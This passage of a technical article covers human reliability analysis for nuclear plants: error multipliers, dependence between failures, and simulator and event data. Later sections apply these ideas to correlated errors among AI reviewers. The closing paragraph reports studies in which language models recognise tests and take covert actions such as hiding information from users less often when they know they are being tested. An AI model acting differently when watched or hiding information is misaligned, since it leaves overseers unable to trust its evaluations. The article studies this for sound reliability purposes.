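She separates two causes. The first is overlapping definitions, which can put one fact about the situation under two PSFs. In SPAR-H, for instance, heavy workload can count as stress, and the need to juggle several tasks can count as complexity. The second is that one condition can lead to another even when their definitions are distinct, as when a lack of time causes stress. Clearer wording can remove the overlap in definitions but not the effect of one condition on another.

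Multiplying the effects of correlated PSFs can give the wrong HEP if researchers measured each multiplier separately, because part of one condition's effect then appears in the other's multiplier. Correlation alone doesn't cause this error. Suppose tasks fail 1 percent of the time normally and 5 percent under time pressure, and that stress has no effect of its own. Time pressure is present in 20 percent of tasks, and stress accompanies 90 percent of those tasks but only 10 percent of the rest. A researcher who compared stressed and unstressed crews would find failure rates of about 3.8 and 1.1 percent, and would give stress a multiplier of 3.4. An analyst who then rated both conditions as bad would calculate an HEP of 0.01 × 5 × 3.4 = 0.17, when the true value is 0.05.

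Fixed multipliers can also underestimate the probability of error. Groth looked for what she calls error contexts, combinations of PSFs that raise the probability of error more than the same PSFs would separately. A misleading instrument may do little harm if the crew has time to check it against others, and a short deadline may do little harm if the instruments are good, but the two together could be disastrous. Fixed multipliers can't represent this, because a misleading instrument multiplies the HEP by 50 however much time the crew has.

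Ratings are another weak point. According to Whaley and colleagues, a procedure that lacks important information is "incomplete", and one that contains wrong information or is hard to use is "available, but poor". They acknowledge that the distinction can be hard to make, yet it changes the HEP by a factor of four. They also warn against relying on precise time estimates, because a few minutes can move a diagnosis from one level to the next and change its HEP tenfold. The guidance also mistakenly describes the credit for symptom-oriented procedures as a factor of 10, although the published multiplier of 0.5 only halves the HEP.

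When the analyst lacks the information to rate a PSF, SPAR-H assigns it a multiplier of 1. This keeps analysts from inventing problems, but it also gives an uninspected procedure the same multiplier as one inspected and found adequate.

Boring and Blackman argue that PSF-based methods improve agreement between analysts because the calculation is simple. Two analysts who agree on the ratings will get the same HEP, but the calculation doesn't ensure that they agree on the ratings or that the HEP matches what crews do. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its partners examined both questions in the International HRA Empirical Study.

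### Attempts to fix the problem

The least disruptive fix is to rate PSFs more carefully. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to change a PSF from nominal only if it drives performance in its own right, and not if it is a side effect of another PSF. If a crew's main difficulty is that it has five minutes to act, the analyst should give available time a worse rating and keep complexity nominal. In the feed-and-bleed example, an analyst who decided that the stress came entirely from the complexity would drop the stress multiplier of 2 and get a diagnosis HEP of 0.25. The advice reduces double counting, but it makes the result depend even more on the analyst's view of causes.

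Petro-HRA, which a Norwegian-led team adapted from SPAR-H for the oil and gas industry, has narrower definitions. It limits the stress PSF to the fear of physical or psychological harm, so workload no longer counts as stress. It divides work processes into two factors, one for teamwork and one for attitudes and management support, adds the physical working environment and removes fitness for duty. It also drops the distinction between diagnosis and action, on the view that nearly every task involves some thought, and uses a single nominal HEP of 0.01. These changes should make ratings easier to agree on, but they deal mainly with overlapping definitions, and most of the arithmetic is still multiplication.

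Groth replaced the multiplication with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each condition is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and every node has a table of its probabilities given the states of the nodes that feed into it. An arrow from time pressure to stress can represent that they occur together, and the table for human error can contain whatever probability the evidence supports for each combination of conditions. To find the arrows, she analyzed event data from an NRC database and from earlier work at Maryland, using correlations and factor analysis, which finds groups of variables that vary together. Her final model has nine groups of PSFs.

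Researchers have since built a Bayesian-network version of SPAR-H that handles missing information better. Suppose nobody has inspected a procedure, but experience suggests an 80 percent chance that it is adequate, a 15 percent chance that it is poor and a 5 percent chance that it is incomplete. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.55, so the HEP for a diagnosis with no other problems would be about 0.026 instead of 0.01. The network calculates this automatically and updates the result when someone reads the procedure.

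The network still needs numbers, and few are available. Groth writes that because the data are so limited, her work is important for its method of building models and not necessarily for the models themselves. Her data also describe plant events, so the correlations may not hold during an ordinary shift.

The best argument for multipliers is that they require few estimates. The levels in SPAR-H can combine in 32,400 ways for diagnosis alone. A table with a separate HEP for each combination could represent every interaction, but nobody could fill it in from the records of nuclear crews. SPAR-H covers all the combinations with 22 ratings other than nominal. The NRC's later method, IDHEAS, also avoids estimating each combination separately, but it adds the weights of most PSFs instead of multiplying them. With a language-model agent, testers could run many of the combinations directly and find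 out which conditions have effects that add, which have effects that multiply, and which are harmless until they occur together.

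## A station blackout: actions that fail together

The methods described so far estimate the probability of one failure at a time. Many accidents happen only after several failures, because the crew usually has more than one way to keep the reactor cool. In a station blackout, the plant loses outside power and its emergency generators fail, so every pump that runs on alternating current stops. Steam from the reactor's heat can still drive a feedwater pump, and batteries keep the instruments working for some hours. During that time the crew may try to restart a generator, connect a portable one or restore outside power, and people have to go into the plant to open steam valves by hand.

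Suppose the core melts only if the crew fails at four separate actions, each with an HEP of 0.01, and that a blackout occurs once in 100 years. These are invented numbers. Multiplying them gives

0.01 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001 per year,

or once in ten billion years, about twice the age of the Earth. Nobody should believe this. The same few people attempt all four actions with the same failing instruments, and a crew that misunderstood the electrical fault during the first attempt may well misunderstand it during the fourth.

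The error can also go unnoticed. PRA software lists the smallest combinations of failures that cause an accident, called minimal cut sets, and discards those whose frequency falls below a cutoff. If the error pushes the product below that cutoff, the software drops the combination from the results and no reviewer sees it.

### Five levels of dependence

THERP corrects the product by raising the HEP of each action after the first. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between an action and the one before it. With *N* as the HEP that the action would have on its own, the handbook gives these equations for its HEP once the previous action has failed:

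| Dependence | HEP after a failure | If *N* = 0.01 | Three checks at 0.01 all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.0595 | 0.000035 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.151 | 0.00023 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.505 | 0.0026 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column is for three successive checks of the same work. If they are independent, all three fail one time in a million. If each is highly dependent on the one before, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.505 × 0.505, or about 0.0026, 2,550 times as high. The second and third checks together then reduce the probability of failure by a factor of only about four.

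All five equations have the form *d* + (1 − *d*)*N*, where *d* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. With probability *d*, the earlier failure makes the next one certain. Otherwise, the next action fails with its usual independent probability, *N*. If the two actions are equally likely to fail, *d* is also the correlation between their failures.

For small values of *N*, the result depends almost entirely on *d*. Under low dependence, reducing the second action's own HEP from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers its HEP after a failure only from 0.0595 to 0.0501. Changing the rating from zero to low makes the improved action about 500 times as likely to fail after a failure, so one judgment about dependence can override an HEP that took weeks to estimate.

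Little evidence supports that judgment. In *Solutions for Enhanced Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools and Methodologies*, Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2023) write that forty years after the handbook there is still no strong empirical evidence for dependence, and that some researchers have questioned whether it is real. An error might even make people more careful. The team looked for evidence in a study of 27 students who used computerized procedures to handle a loss of feedwater on a simplified simulator, in up to three runs each. After an error of commission in the first run, another was four times as likely in the second run and six times as likely in the third. But failing at one step of a procedure did not significantly predict an error at the next step.

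If errors directly caused more errors, the effect should probably be strongest from one step to the next. The pattern fits better with some students having misunderstood the plant, or being worse at the task, and repeating their mistakes in every run. That would still count as dependence in a PRA because the failures cluster, but calming the crew down after an error would do little to prevent the clustering. The sample is small, and the students made errors far more often than licensed operators would.

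### Choosing a level and crediting recovery

SPAR-H uses THERP's equations and has a table for choosing the level of dependence between two actions. The choice depends on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether they are close in time, whether they are in the same place, and whether the crew gets additional cues before the second one.

If the same crew acts again soon afterwards in the same place, dependence is complete, even with new cues. If it acts soon afterwards in a different place, dependence is high. If it acts much later in a different place, dependence is moderate without new cues and low with them. If a different crew acts, dependence is moderate when the actions are close in time and low when they are not. The table's rule for long sequences makes dependence at least moderate for the third failure and at least high for the fourth.

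In the blackout, suppose the four actions are well separated in time and place and the crew gets new cues before each. The questions alone would give low dependence throughout, but the rule for long sequences raises the last two levels. The probability that all four fail is then

0.01 × 0.0595 × 0.151 × 0.505 ≈ 0.000045,

about 4,500 times the independent product.

Dependence affects recovery in the same way. Suppose a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position one time in 100, and a checker working independently would miss the error one time in ten. The error would then survive one time in 1,000. Under high dependence, the checker misses it with probability (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, so it survives 5.5 times in 1,000, and the check cuts the risk by slightly less than half. Bell and Swain halved the senior operator's HEP because a colleague might remind him, which is about the credit that high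 dependence allows. To justify more credit, the analyst needs something that separates the checker from the original error, such as a new alarm or a person who has not yet formed a view.

A full PRA can contain too many combinations for anyone to assess each one from scratch. According to Ulrich and colleagues, analysts currently start by running the model with every HEP set to around 0.9, so that combinations don't drop below the cutoff. Software sorts the failures in each combination by when the crew should respond, then assigns a dependence level to each successive pair. Analysts correct the levels that look wrong, and each correction usually applies to that pair wherever it occurs in the model. But a correction that suits one accident sequence may not suit another. For example, operators may have 30 minutes before they need a backup injection system in one sequence and 200 minutes in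 another, where an earlier system has worked for a while. Ulrich and colleagues propose rules that tie each correction to the accident sequence.

### The dispute over a floor

The NRC's 2005 guide *Good Practices for Implementing HRA* (NUREG-1792) suggested a lower limit of about 0.00001 for the combined probability of all the human failures in a cut set, unless the analyst could justify a smaller value. The reason was that it is hard to rule out other shared causes, including "random events such as even a heart attack". Later guidance sometimes relaxed the limit to 0.000001. In the blackout, the original limit would raise the product calculated by assuming independent failures a thousandfold, but it would not change the SPAR-H result, which is already higher.

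Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, think the NRC may have meant the number as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence, although many analysts have treated it as absolute. They accept the main reasons for having a floor. It keeps important combinations visible, protects against careless dependence analysis, and allows for causes that no HRA method includes, such as a poor safety culture.

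A heart attack is not the best example of such a cause, because the rest of the crew might still do the work. At the rate Whaley and colleagues cite, about one in a million per hour, the probability that one member of a crew of five dies of a heart attack during a four-hour accident is about 0.00002. That is close to the suggested floor. A review of 35 operating events at nuclear plants, summarized by Presley and colleagues, offers better support. Most of the events involved between six and twelve small failures, none of them significant alone. Common causes included poor command and control, inadequate maintenance, and known problems that nobody had fixed. A PRA that models only complete failures of important equipment leaves most of this out.

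Critics object that applying the floor everywhere can count the same cause more than once. Suppose two cut sets begin with the same accident and share two human failures but differ in the third. In each, the calculated probability of all three human failures is below the floor, so the analyst raises it to 0.00001, and the model adds the two values to get 0.00002. If the floor represents a heart attack that disables the crew, the same heart attack causes the failures in both cut sets, and the total should be 0.00001. A model with hundreds of such cut sets could count one hypothetical heart attack hundreds of times.

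A floor also gives the same probability to an accident with two or three chances of recovery as to one with four or five, which distorts the ranking plants use to plan training. Analysts can't learn from it what to improve, and it can make some models much slower to run. If the floor is close to a regulatory threshold, an arbitrary number may determine the decision.

These authors are right about double counting, although several of them work for the American electricity industry's research institute or its contractors, and plants generally benefit from lower risk estimates. One remedy would be to put the shared cause into the fault tree as a single event, as PRAs already do for equipment, so that the software counts it once. The analyst would still have to choose that event's probability, and there is no good source for it.

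### Tracing dependence to its causes

Under the NRC's newer guidance, the analyst first identifies why one failure would make another more likely, which THERP's levels don't record. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) lists five links to look for between two failures: the same function or system, closeness in time, the same people, the same location and the same procedure. If none applies, the analyst treats the failures as independent. If a faulty procedure probably caused the first failure, the second action uses the same procedure, and there is no opportunity to recover in between, the analyst treats the second failure as certain.

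In all other cases the analyst considers how the first failure would change the conditions for the second action. Each change that the analyst can't rule out has a low, medium or high value *P*ᵢ. With *P*₂ as the HEP of the second action alone, the screening estimate is

HEP after a failure = 1 − (1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₁′)(1 − *P*₂′)…,

where *P*₁′, *P*₂′ and so on are the values for the changes. The formula treats each change as a separate way to fail.

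Suppose the crew in the blackout has failed to restart an emergency generator and now has to connect a portable one, with an HEP of 0.01 on its own. The failed restart has left the crew inclined to keep working on the old generator (0.05). The time left is between two and three times what the job requires (0.01), and the crew feels more time pressure (0.002). If the analyst can rule out everything else, the HEP is

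1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.998 = 0.071.

This lies between THERP's low and moderate levels, so the number is not very different. The advantage is that the analyst can see what would lower it. If crews trained on switching to the portable generator after a failed restart, the analyst could remove the 0.05, and the HEP would fall to 0.022. Kichline and colleagues give a similar example for feed and bleed. Crews practice it as the last resort after other measures have failed, so the earlier failures don't make it unfamiliar.

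An analyst can still double count. A mistaken belief about the plant appears under both "same function" and "same people", and entering the 0.05 twice would give 0.12 instead of 0.071. The guidance includes a summary table to catch this. When information is missing, the analyst must keep the change and give it the high value, whereas SPAR-H sets an unknown PSF to 1.

Kichline and colleagues leave the dispute over the floor unresolved. They say a minimum joint probability may apply even when the analyst has ruled out every change, but they don't explain how to apply it. Their document is a research letter, not regulatory guidance. Four years after its publication, the NRC notice *Research Information Letter Report* (2025, docket NRC-2025-0089) invited public comments on it until January 26, 2026. The NRC doesn't appear to have published a revised version since.

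A second approach uses Bayesian networks, which Groth applied to correlated PSFs. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, PSAM 18, July 2026) distinguishes two ways in which one failure can affect the estimate for another. The first failure can change the conditions, for example by using up time, or it can be evidence about existing conditions. If a crew misreads a procedure, the procedure is more likely to be a bad one, which raises the HEP for the next task that relies on it.

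Cheng and colleagues analyze a station blackout. About ten minutes after the power fails, three operators leave to open steam relief valves by hand, which takes about 128 turns. The crew must follow the right procedure and then operate the right valves. Both tasks depend on stress, which has a 33.3 percent chance of being bad, and on teamwork, which has a 43.8 percent chance. Cheng and colleagues assume that the operators communicate successfully during the first task. Given this evidence, the chance of bad stress falls to 32.3 percent and the chance of bad teamwork to 43.0 percent. The human error probability for acting on the wrong component then falls from 0.0004566 to 0.0004468, or by about 2 percent.

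Cheng and colleagues make a mistake in the published calculation. Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of successful communication, which is about 0.987 in the paper's own table, but they divide by 1. The correct figures are 43.6 percent for teamwork and 32.7 percent for stress, so the HEP should fall by closer to 1 percent. The effect is tiny either way, because success was expected and observing it adds little information. Kichline and colleagues give no such credit for success, although they do allow a relevant success between two failures to break the dependence between them.

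A failure is much more informative. With the same table, a miscommunication would raise the estimated chance of bad stress from 33 to 79 percent and of bad teamwork from 44 to 60 percent. If a second task had the same probabilities of failure under each condition, its HEP would roughly double, from 0.013 to 0.026, compared with 0.062 under THERP's low dependence. THERP's levels may be too severe for tasks that share only stress and teamwork, or the network may be missing the most important shared cause, such as a wrong belief about what has happened to the plant. Cheng and Mosleh (2025), in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis*, had already observed that the root causes are often shared organizational or design factors that remain underexplored.

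### AI reviewers in series

A company might have one language model write a maintenance procedure and three others check it for errors. If each reviewer misses a dangerous error 10 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. Under high dependence, the probability that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 3 percent. Copies of one model would obviously share failures, but it is less clear whether different models fail independently.

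Software engineers faced this question when some proposed having separate teams write the same program for critical systems and letting the versions vote. The proposal assumed that separate teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They used the same specification but worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

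The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on roughly 130 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who had never met made equivalent mistakes on them. Having several versions still helped, since most of the inputs that caused failures did so in only one version, but it helped much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

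Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping text and often with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match one time in three. Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

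Some of that agreement may come from errors in the tests. If an answer key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. The 60 percent measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it isn't a value of *d*. The risk calculation needs the probability that the second model is wrong given that the first is. The 60 percent matters more for a voting system, where two models with the same wrong answer appear to confirm each other.

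*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined models as judges. It measured how similar two models' mistakes were after adjusting for accuracy, since two very accurate models will often agree whatever their mistakes are like. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' capability. Mistakes also became more similar as models improved. The models in both studies are older than those in use in late 2026, but if that trend has continued, replacing each reviewer with a better one would lower *N* and raise *d*. In the earlier example, halving each reviewer's miss rate to 5 percent while *d* rose from 0.5 to 0.75 would leave the joint probability unchanged at about 0.03.

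The links in IDHEAS-DEP suggest ways to reduce dependence between AI reviewers. Two models that receive the same instructions share a procedure. If the second also reads the first one's favorable verdict, it may adopt the same mistaken view, as a human reviewer might after seeing an AI's answer. Hiding the verdict removes that link. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the result of running a program, provides what SPAR-H calls an additional cue. If Kim and colleagues are right, switching to another company's model reduces dependence less than one might expect.

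With AI reviewers, testers can also measure *d* instead of choosing it from a table. They can plant known errors in documents, run every reviewer on each document, and count how often all of them miss the same error. If three reviewers never all miss the same error in 3,000 independent trials, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the probability of all three missing an error of that kind is below about 0.001. Nobody could run 3,000 blackouts with licensed crews. The result applies to real documents only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as those the writing model makes on its own.

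## Operator databases: where error probabilities come from

Measuring an HEP means dividing the number of errors on a task by the number of opportunities for error. Few sources provide both counts for the same task, which is why many of the values in THERP and its descendants rest on judgment.

Training simulators supply the most data. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compares the NRC's simulator database, SACADA, with the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's, HuREX. Plants also report errors from ordinary operation, and *Verifikation von Zuverlässigkeitsdaten für Personalhandlungen und Datenverbreiterung im Rahmen der PSA* (Preischl, 2010) derives human error probabilities from such reports for the German safety organization GRS. A third source is the research simulator at Halden in Norway. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) summarizes the experiments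 done there. Analysts ask experts for estimates when none of these sources covers a task.

| Source | Size | Example HEP | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACADA | About 18,000 task records | 0.0034 for a decision that follows a procedure (4 failures in 1,169) | Crews expect trouble, and plant staff grade the results |
| HuREX | About 45,000 records of smaller tasks | 0.00043 for gathering information with no urgent distraction | Crews expect trouble, and the records come from one reactor design |
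| German plant events | 37 tasks in 2010 | 0.0016 for pressing a neighboring button (1 error in 948) | Tasks enter the data only if someone made an error |
| Halden experiments | Over 250 runs by more than 60 crews | 0.033 after 14 successes and no failures | Few trials, in unusually hard scenarios |
| Expert judgment | Often a handful of people and no trials | 0.0013 for pressing a neighboring button, from THERP | Experts share assumptions that nobody has tested |

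### Counting errors in training simulators

*The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* (Chang, Bley and colleagues, 2014) describes a database that the NRC developed with the operator of the South Texas Project nuclear plant so that staff could enter data as part of normal training. The unit of data is a training objective, such as identifying which steam generator has ruptured. One scenario with a ruptured tube and a stuck valve has 14 objectives. Staff record whether the crew met each objective and under what conditions. The NRC has published part of the database, with records up to March 2019. Each row gives a set of conditions, the number of trials and the number of unsatisfactory performances.

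Both counts are therefore available, but an unsatisfactory performance isn't always a human failure event. Some objectives concern declaring an emergency level or making a public-address announcement, and a crew that misses those can still cool the reactor. Plant staff who grade their own colleagues may also be lenient.

HuREX analysts instead watch videos of the sessions and read the simulator's logs. They divide each procedure into primitive tasks, such as reading an indicator or ordering someone to start a pump. These tasks are smaller than SACADA's, so HuREX's larger number of records doesn't mean that the Koreans observed more crews or accidents.

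Kim and colleagues use both databases to estimate the probability that a crew fails at feed and bleed after losing all feedwater. SACADA has between 60,000 and 3 million possible combinations of conditions for each type of mental task, so 18,000 records leave most combinations empty. An analyst must decide which records are similar enough to pool. Two of the analyses they describe divide the job into the same three tasks, but one uses only records with identical conditions and the other adds similar ones:

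| Task | Identical conditions only | Similar conditions added |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the reactor is losing its cooling | 0.0033 | 2 in 155, or 0.013 |
| Decide what to do | 0.053 | 4 in 1,169, or 0.0034 |
| Carry out the actions | 0.0050 | 1 in 420, or 0.0024 |
| Failure at any of the three | 0.061 | 0.019 |

The totals differ by a factor of about three, but the values for the decision differ by a factor of nearly 16. The narrow estimate of 0.053 could come from a single failure in 19 trials. The broad estimate uses a larger sample but assumes, for example, that crews decide about equally well with normal and extensive time. A third analysis divides the job into 11 tasks and gives a total of 0.039. All three totals are several times the 0.006 in the NRC course's fault tree, but they describe a particular plant, and Kim and colleagues warn against using them elsewhere.

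HuREX also gives 0.039, but this agreement means little. The Korean plant has a different control room, and someone has to leave it to supply power to the valves. The data alone give 0.078, which the analysts halve because the procedure later requires the crew to check the result. The factor of one half comes from a rule about dependence, not from HuREX records.

### What simulators distort

Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, whereas operators in a real control room may see nothing serious for years and first have to accept that an alarm is genuine. Simulator data will therefore tend to understate the probability of missing or dismissing a warning.

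Simulator exercises also lack real stakes. Feed and bleed releases radioactive coolant into the containment building, and a crew in a real accident might hesitate longer before using it than a crew that can restart the exercise. Fear could impair thinking too, although the danger could make some people more careful.

Other features make simulator sessions harder than real events. Instructors combine malfunctions to get more training out of an hour. All three feed-and-bleed scenarios in SACADA begin with a leaking steam generator tube, and one adds a steam leak, an electrical fault and a failure of the turbine controls. An HEP from such a session could be too high for a simple loss of feedwater, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear. Typical training provides little data on large earthquakes, fires in the control room and much of the work elsewhere in the plant.

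### The missing denominator

Event reports avoid these distortions because the plant, the crew and the consequences are real. But they record errors and almost never the occasions when the same task went well, so the number of reports doesn't show which error is more likely. Suppose a country's reports contain 20 cases of operators using the wrong switch and two of crews misdiagnosing an accident. If operators used switches 200,000 times and crews had to diagnose accidents 20 times, the human error probabilities are 0.0001 for the switch and 0.1 for the diagnosis.

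Reports can still show which conditions accompany errors. In *Evaluation of Human Reliability on the Basis of Operational Experience*, Sträter (2000) identified 30 such conditions in 165 German events. His results agreed well overall with the 79 THERP items he compared them to, with some deviations that matter for risk models.

To calculate error probabilities, Preischl wanted reliable counts of how many times each task was performed. The GRS database held nearly 6,000 reportable events up to the end of 2006, and human error played a part in roughly 40 to 50 percent of them. He kept only errors that occurred in countable tasks, such as periodic tests, and that immediately triggered a report, for example by shutting down the reactor. The second condition matters because plants don't normally report an error that someone corrects in time, so for most tasks the count of errors is incomplete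 as well.

These conditions left 126 candidates. Preischl's team then had to reconstruct the circumstances with plant staff, often many years later, and finished 37 usable cases within the project. In one, an operator was returning valves to their normal positions after a test and pressed a nearby button that opened a relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit. Operators had performed the task 948 times, with this one error.

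For *n* errors in *m* opportunities, Preischl estimates the HEP as

HEP = (*n* + 0.5) / (*m* + 1).

This is the mean of a Bayesian estimate with a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting distribution when no other information is available. The mean here is 1.5/949, or 0.0016, with a 90 percent range from 0.00018 to 0.0041. THERP's mean for the same type of error is 0.0013.

Other cases came from less obvious work. At one plant, an operator cleaning the main control desk, a weekly night-shift task, bumped a key switch and shut down the reactor. This was one error in 1,200 cleanings, and the HEP is 0.0012. The HEP was much higher, at 0.031, for a task in which a technician put a test pin into the wrong socket, with one error in 48 opportunities.

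Since most of these cases contain exactly one error, the estimated HEP depends almost entirely on how often people did the task. Selecting tasks from error reports also pushes the estimates upward. Suppose people have performed each of 100 different tasks 1,000 times, and each task has a true HEP of 0.0001. About ten of the tasks will have produced an error. An analyst who starts from the error reports will miss the other 90 tasks and estimate an HEP of about 0.0015 for each of the ten, which is 15 times the true value.

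A later project partly addressed this by working with one plant to examine events below the reporting threshold, which added 18 HEPs. *Human error probabilities from operational experience of German nuclear power plants* (Preischl and Hellmich, 2016) brings the total to 74 usable estimates. THERP has no value for 48 of them and agrees with the German data for 18 of the other 26. This agreement is encouraging for THERP, but it isn't hard to achieve, because a range based on one error can span a factor of more than 20.

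None of the 37 cases from 2010 happened after an accident had begun. Preischl argues that analysts can still use them, because routine work can supply the nominal HEP and a PSF can then account for stress. Hollnagel rejected this assumption when he proposed that people work differently under bad conditions. The assumption seems reasonable for pressing the wrong button but doubtful for misunderstanding an accident. Preischl found no cases that could test THERP's diagnosis curve.

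### How much fourteen crews can show

Halden researchers can stage the accidents that plant records lack. Between 2002 and 2018 they ran more than 30 scenarios, many of them outside normal training, with failed instruments or procedures that didn't fit the situation. Analysts have used the results to test HRA methods, but the small number of crews limits what they can conclude about any one HEP.

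Bye gives two examples. If seven crews out of seven fail, the evidence is strong. The formula above gives a mean of 7.5/8, or 0.94, and a 95 percent probability that the HEP is higher than 0.77. If 14 crews out of 14 succeed, the mean is

0.5 / 15 ≈ 0.033,

and the HEP could easily be anywhere below 0.13. Fourteen successes are almost as likely with a true HEP of 0.01 (87 percent) as with one of 0.00001 (nearly 100 percent), so the experiment can't distinguish them. To a risk model, that difference is a factor of 1,000.

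When nobody fails, the result depends heavily on the prior. One of the SACADA analyses gives every combination of conditions a prior HEP of 0.001, but weights that prior as if it were a thousandth of one trial. The estimate is then

(0.001 × 0.001 + failures) / (0.001 + trials).

The prior hardly matters when the data include many failures. But with 14 successes and no failures, the same formula gives a failure probability of 0.00000007, or about one in 14 million. A prior chosen to have almost no influence can therefore produce extreme confidence from 14 trials.

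A direct demonstration takes far more data. To show with 95 percent confidence that an HEP is below 0.001, the testers need enough trials that a component with an HEP of 0.001 would get through all of them without a failure only 5 percent of the time. The number *N* satisfies

(1 − 0.001)ᴺ = 0.05, so *N* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The usual shortcut for finding how many trials are needed is to divide 3 by the target error probability, which gives 3,000 failure-free trials for 0.001 and 300,000 for 0.00001. If one trial fails, the requirement for 0.001 rises to about 4,700. Halden logged about 250 runs in 16 years across all its scenarios. At that pace, 3,000 runs of a single scenario would take nearly 200 years.

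The trials also have to be independent. If 30 crews performed 100 trials each, and any two results from the same crew had a correlation of 0.05, the 3,000 trials would contain about as much information as 500 independent ones.

Halden has tried to get more data with what Bye calls micro-tasks. The researchers freeze the simulated plant, ask an operator to identify or check something, and record the accuracy and response time. This could provide nominal HEPs for reading displays, but it removes the context that made the full scenarios informative. Bye says data cannot replace HRA methods, except perhaps in well-defined situations. The larger studies have taught researchers more about why crews struggle. Bye reports that teamwork matters more as scenarios become complex, and that misleading or failed instruments are extremely challenging.

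### Asking experts

Where the databases lack data, analysts use expert judgment. In a structured elicitation, a facilitator gives several experts the same description of the task and collects their estimates separately, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. The experts then explain their reasons and may revise their numbers. Finally, the facilitator combines the estimates, and the result depends on the method. If three experts estimate 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.037, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.01.

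People are usually better at comparing tasks than at choosing between 0.001 and 0.0001. The Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM), one of the approaches that Sträter examined, makes use of this. Experts weight and rate the PSFs to give each task an index, *S*, and the analyst converts the index to a probability with

log HEP = *aS* + *b*.

Two tasks with known HEPs fix *a* and *b*. Suppose a task with an index of 0.2 has an HEP of 0.1, and one with an index of 0.8 has an HEP of 0.001. A new task with an index of 0.5 then gets an HEP of 0.01. If the second known HEP should have been 0.0001, the new task's HEP falls to about 0.003, even though the experts' judgment of that task hasn't changed. SLIM therefore needs only two known HEPs, but both have to be accurate.

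The experts' shared background is a more serious problem. Five former operators who trained at similar plants may agree closely and all underestimate an accident that none of them has seen. Preischl thinks THERP's developers probably had American plants of the late 1970s in mind when they estimated its values.

Analysts mix judgment with data. The NRC's IDHEAS-DATA report collects published error data for the agency's newer method. *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) combines SACADA records with expert knowledge and psychological research in three Bayesian networks. Levine checks the results against the German plant data, which is useful because the two sources have different biases.

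### Cheap trials for AI components

Testers can run many more trials on an AI component than on a human crew. If one run of a diagnostic adviser costs ten cents, 3,000 runs cost $300. Testers can also copy the component exactly, which no one can do with a crew. A failure-free result in 3,000 runs would put a tighter bound on the error probability than any experiment at Halden.

That bound applies only to the operational profile of the test. If the hypothetical classifier that struggles with steam passes 3,000 tests without an error, but only 1 percent of the test images contain steam, the 95 percent bound on its error rate for steam images rests on 30 images and is about 0.095. In an accident where half the images contain steam, the tests can't rule out an overall error rate of nearly 5 percent, although the reported bound was 0.001. Testing another 3,000 images with the same mix would help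 much less than testing 3,000 with steam. Rerunning one scenario thousands of times has the same weakness as testing the same few crews repeatedly.

After an update to the component, it is unclear how much the old results still count. Testers could give them partial credit, for example by counting 3,000 earlier successes as 300. If the new version then passes all 200 new tests, the Jeffreys mean is 0.5/501, or 0.001, compared with 0.0025 from the new tests alone. They have no formula for checking whether one tenth is the right credit, and if a small update breaks one rare skill, the old results would deserve no credit for tasks that need it.

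A language model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, much as a crew in a simulator expects trouble. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that recognizing a test also changes how models act. They trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users, and the rate for the o3 model fell from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often referred to being in a test, and experiments showed that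 this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. More capable models than these 2025 ones are probably better at recognizing tests.

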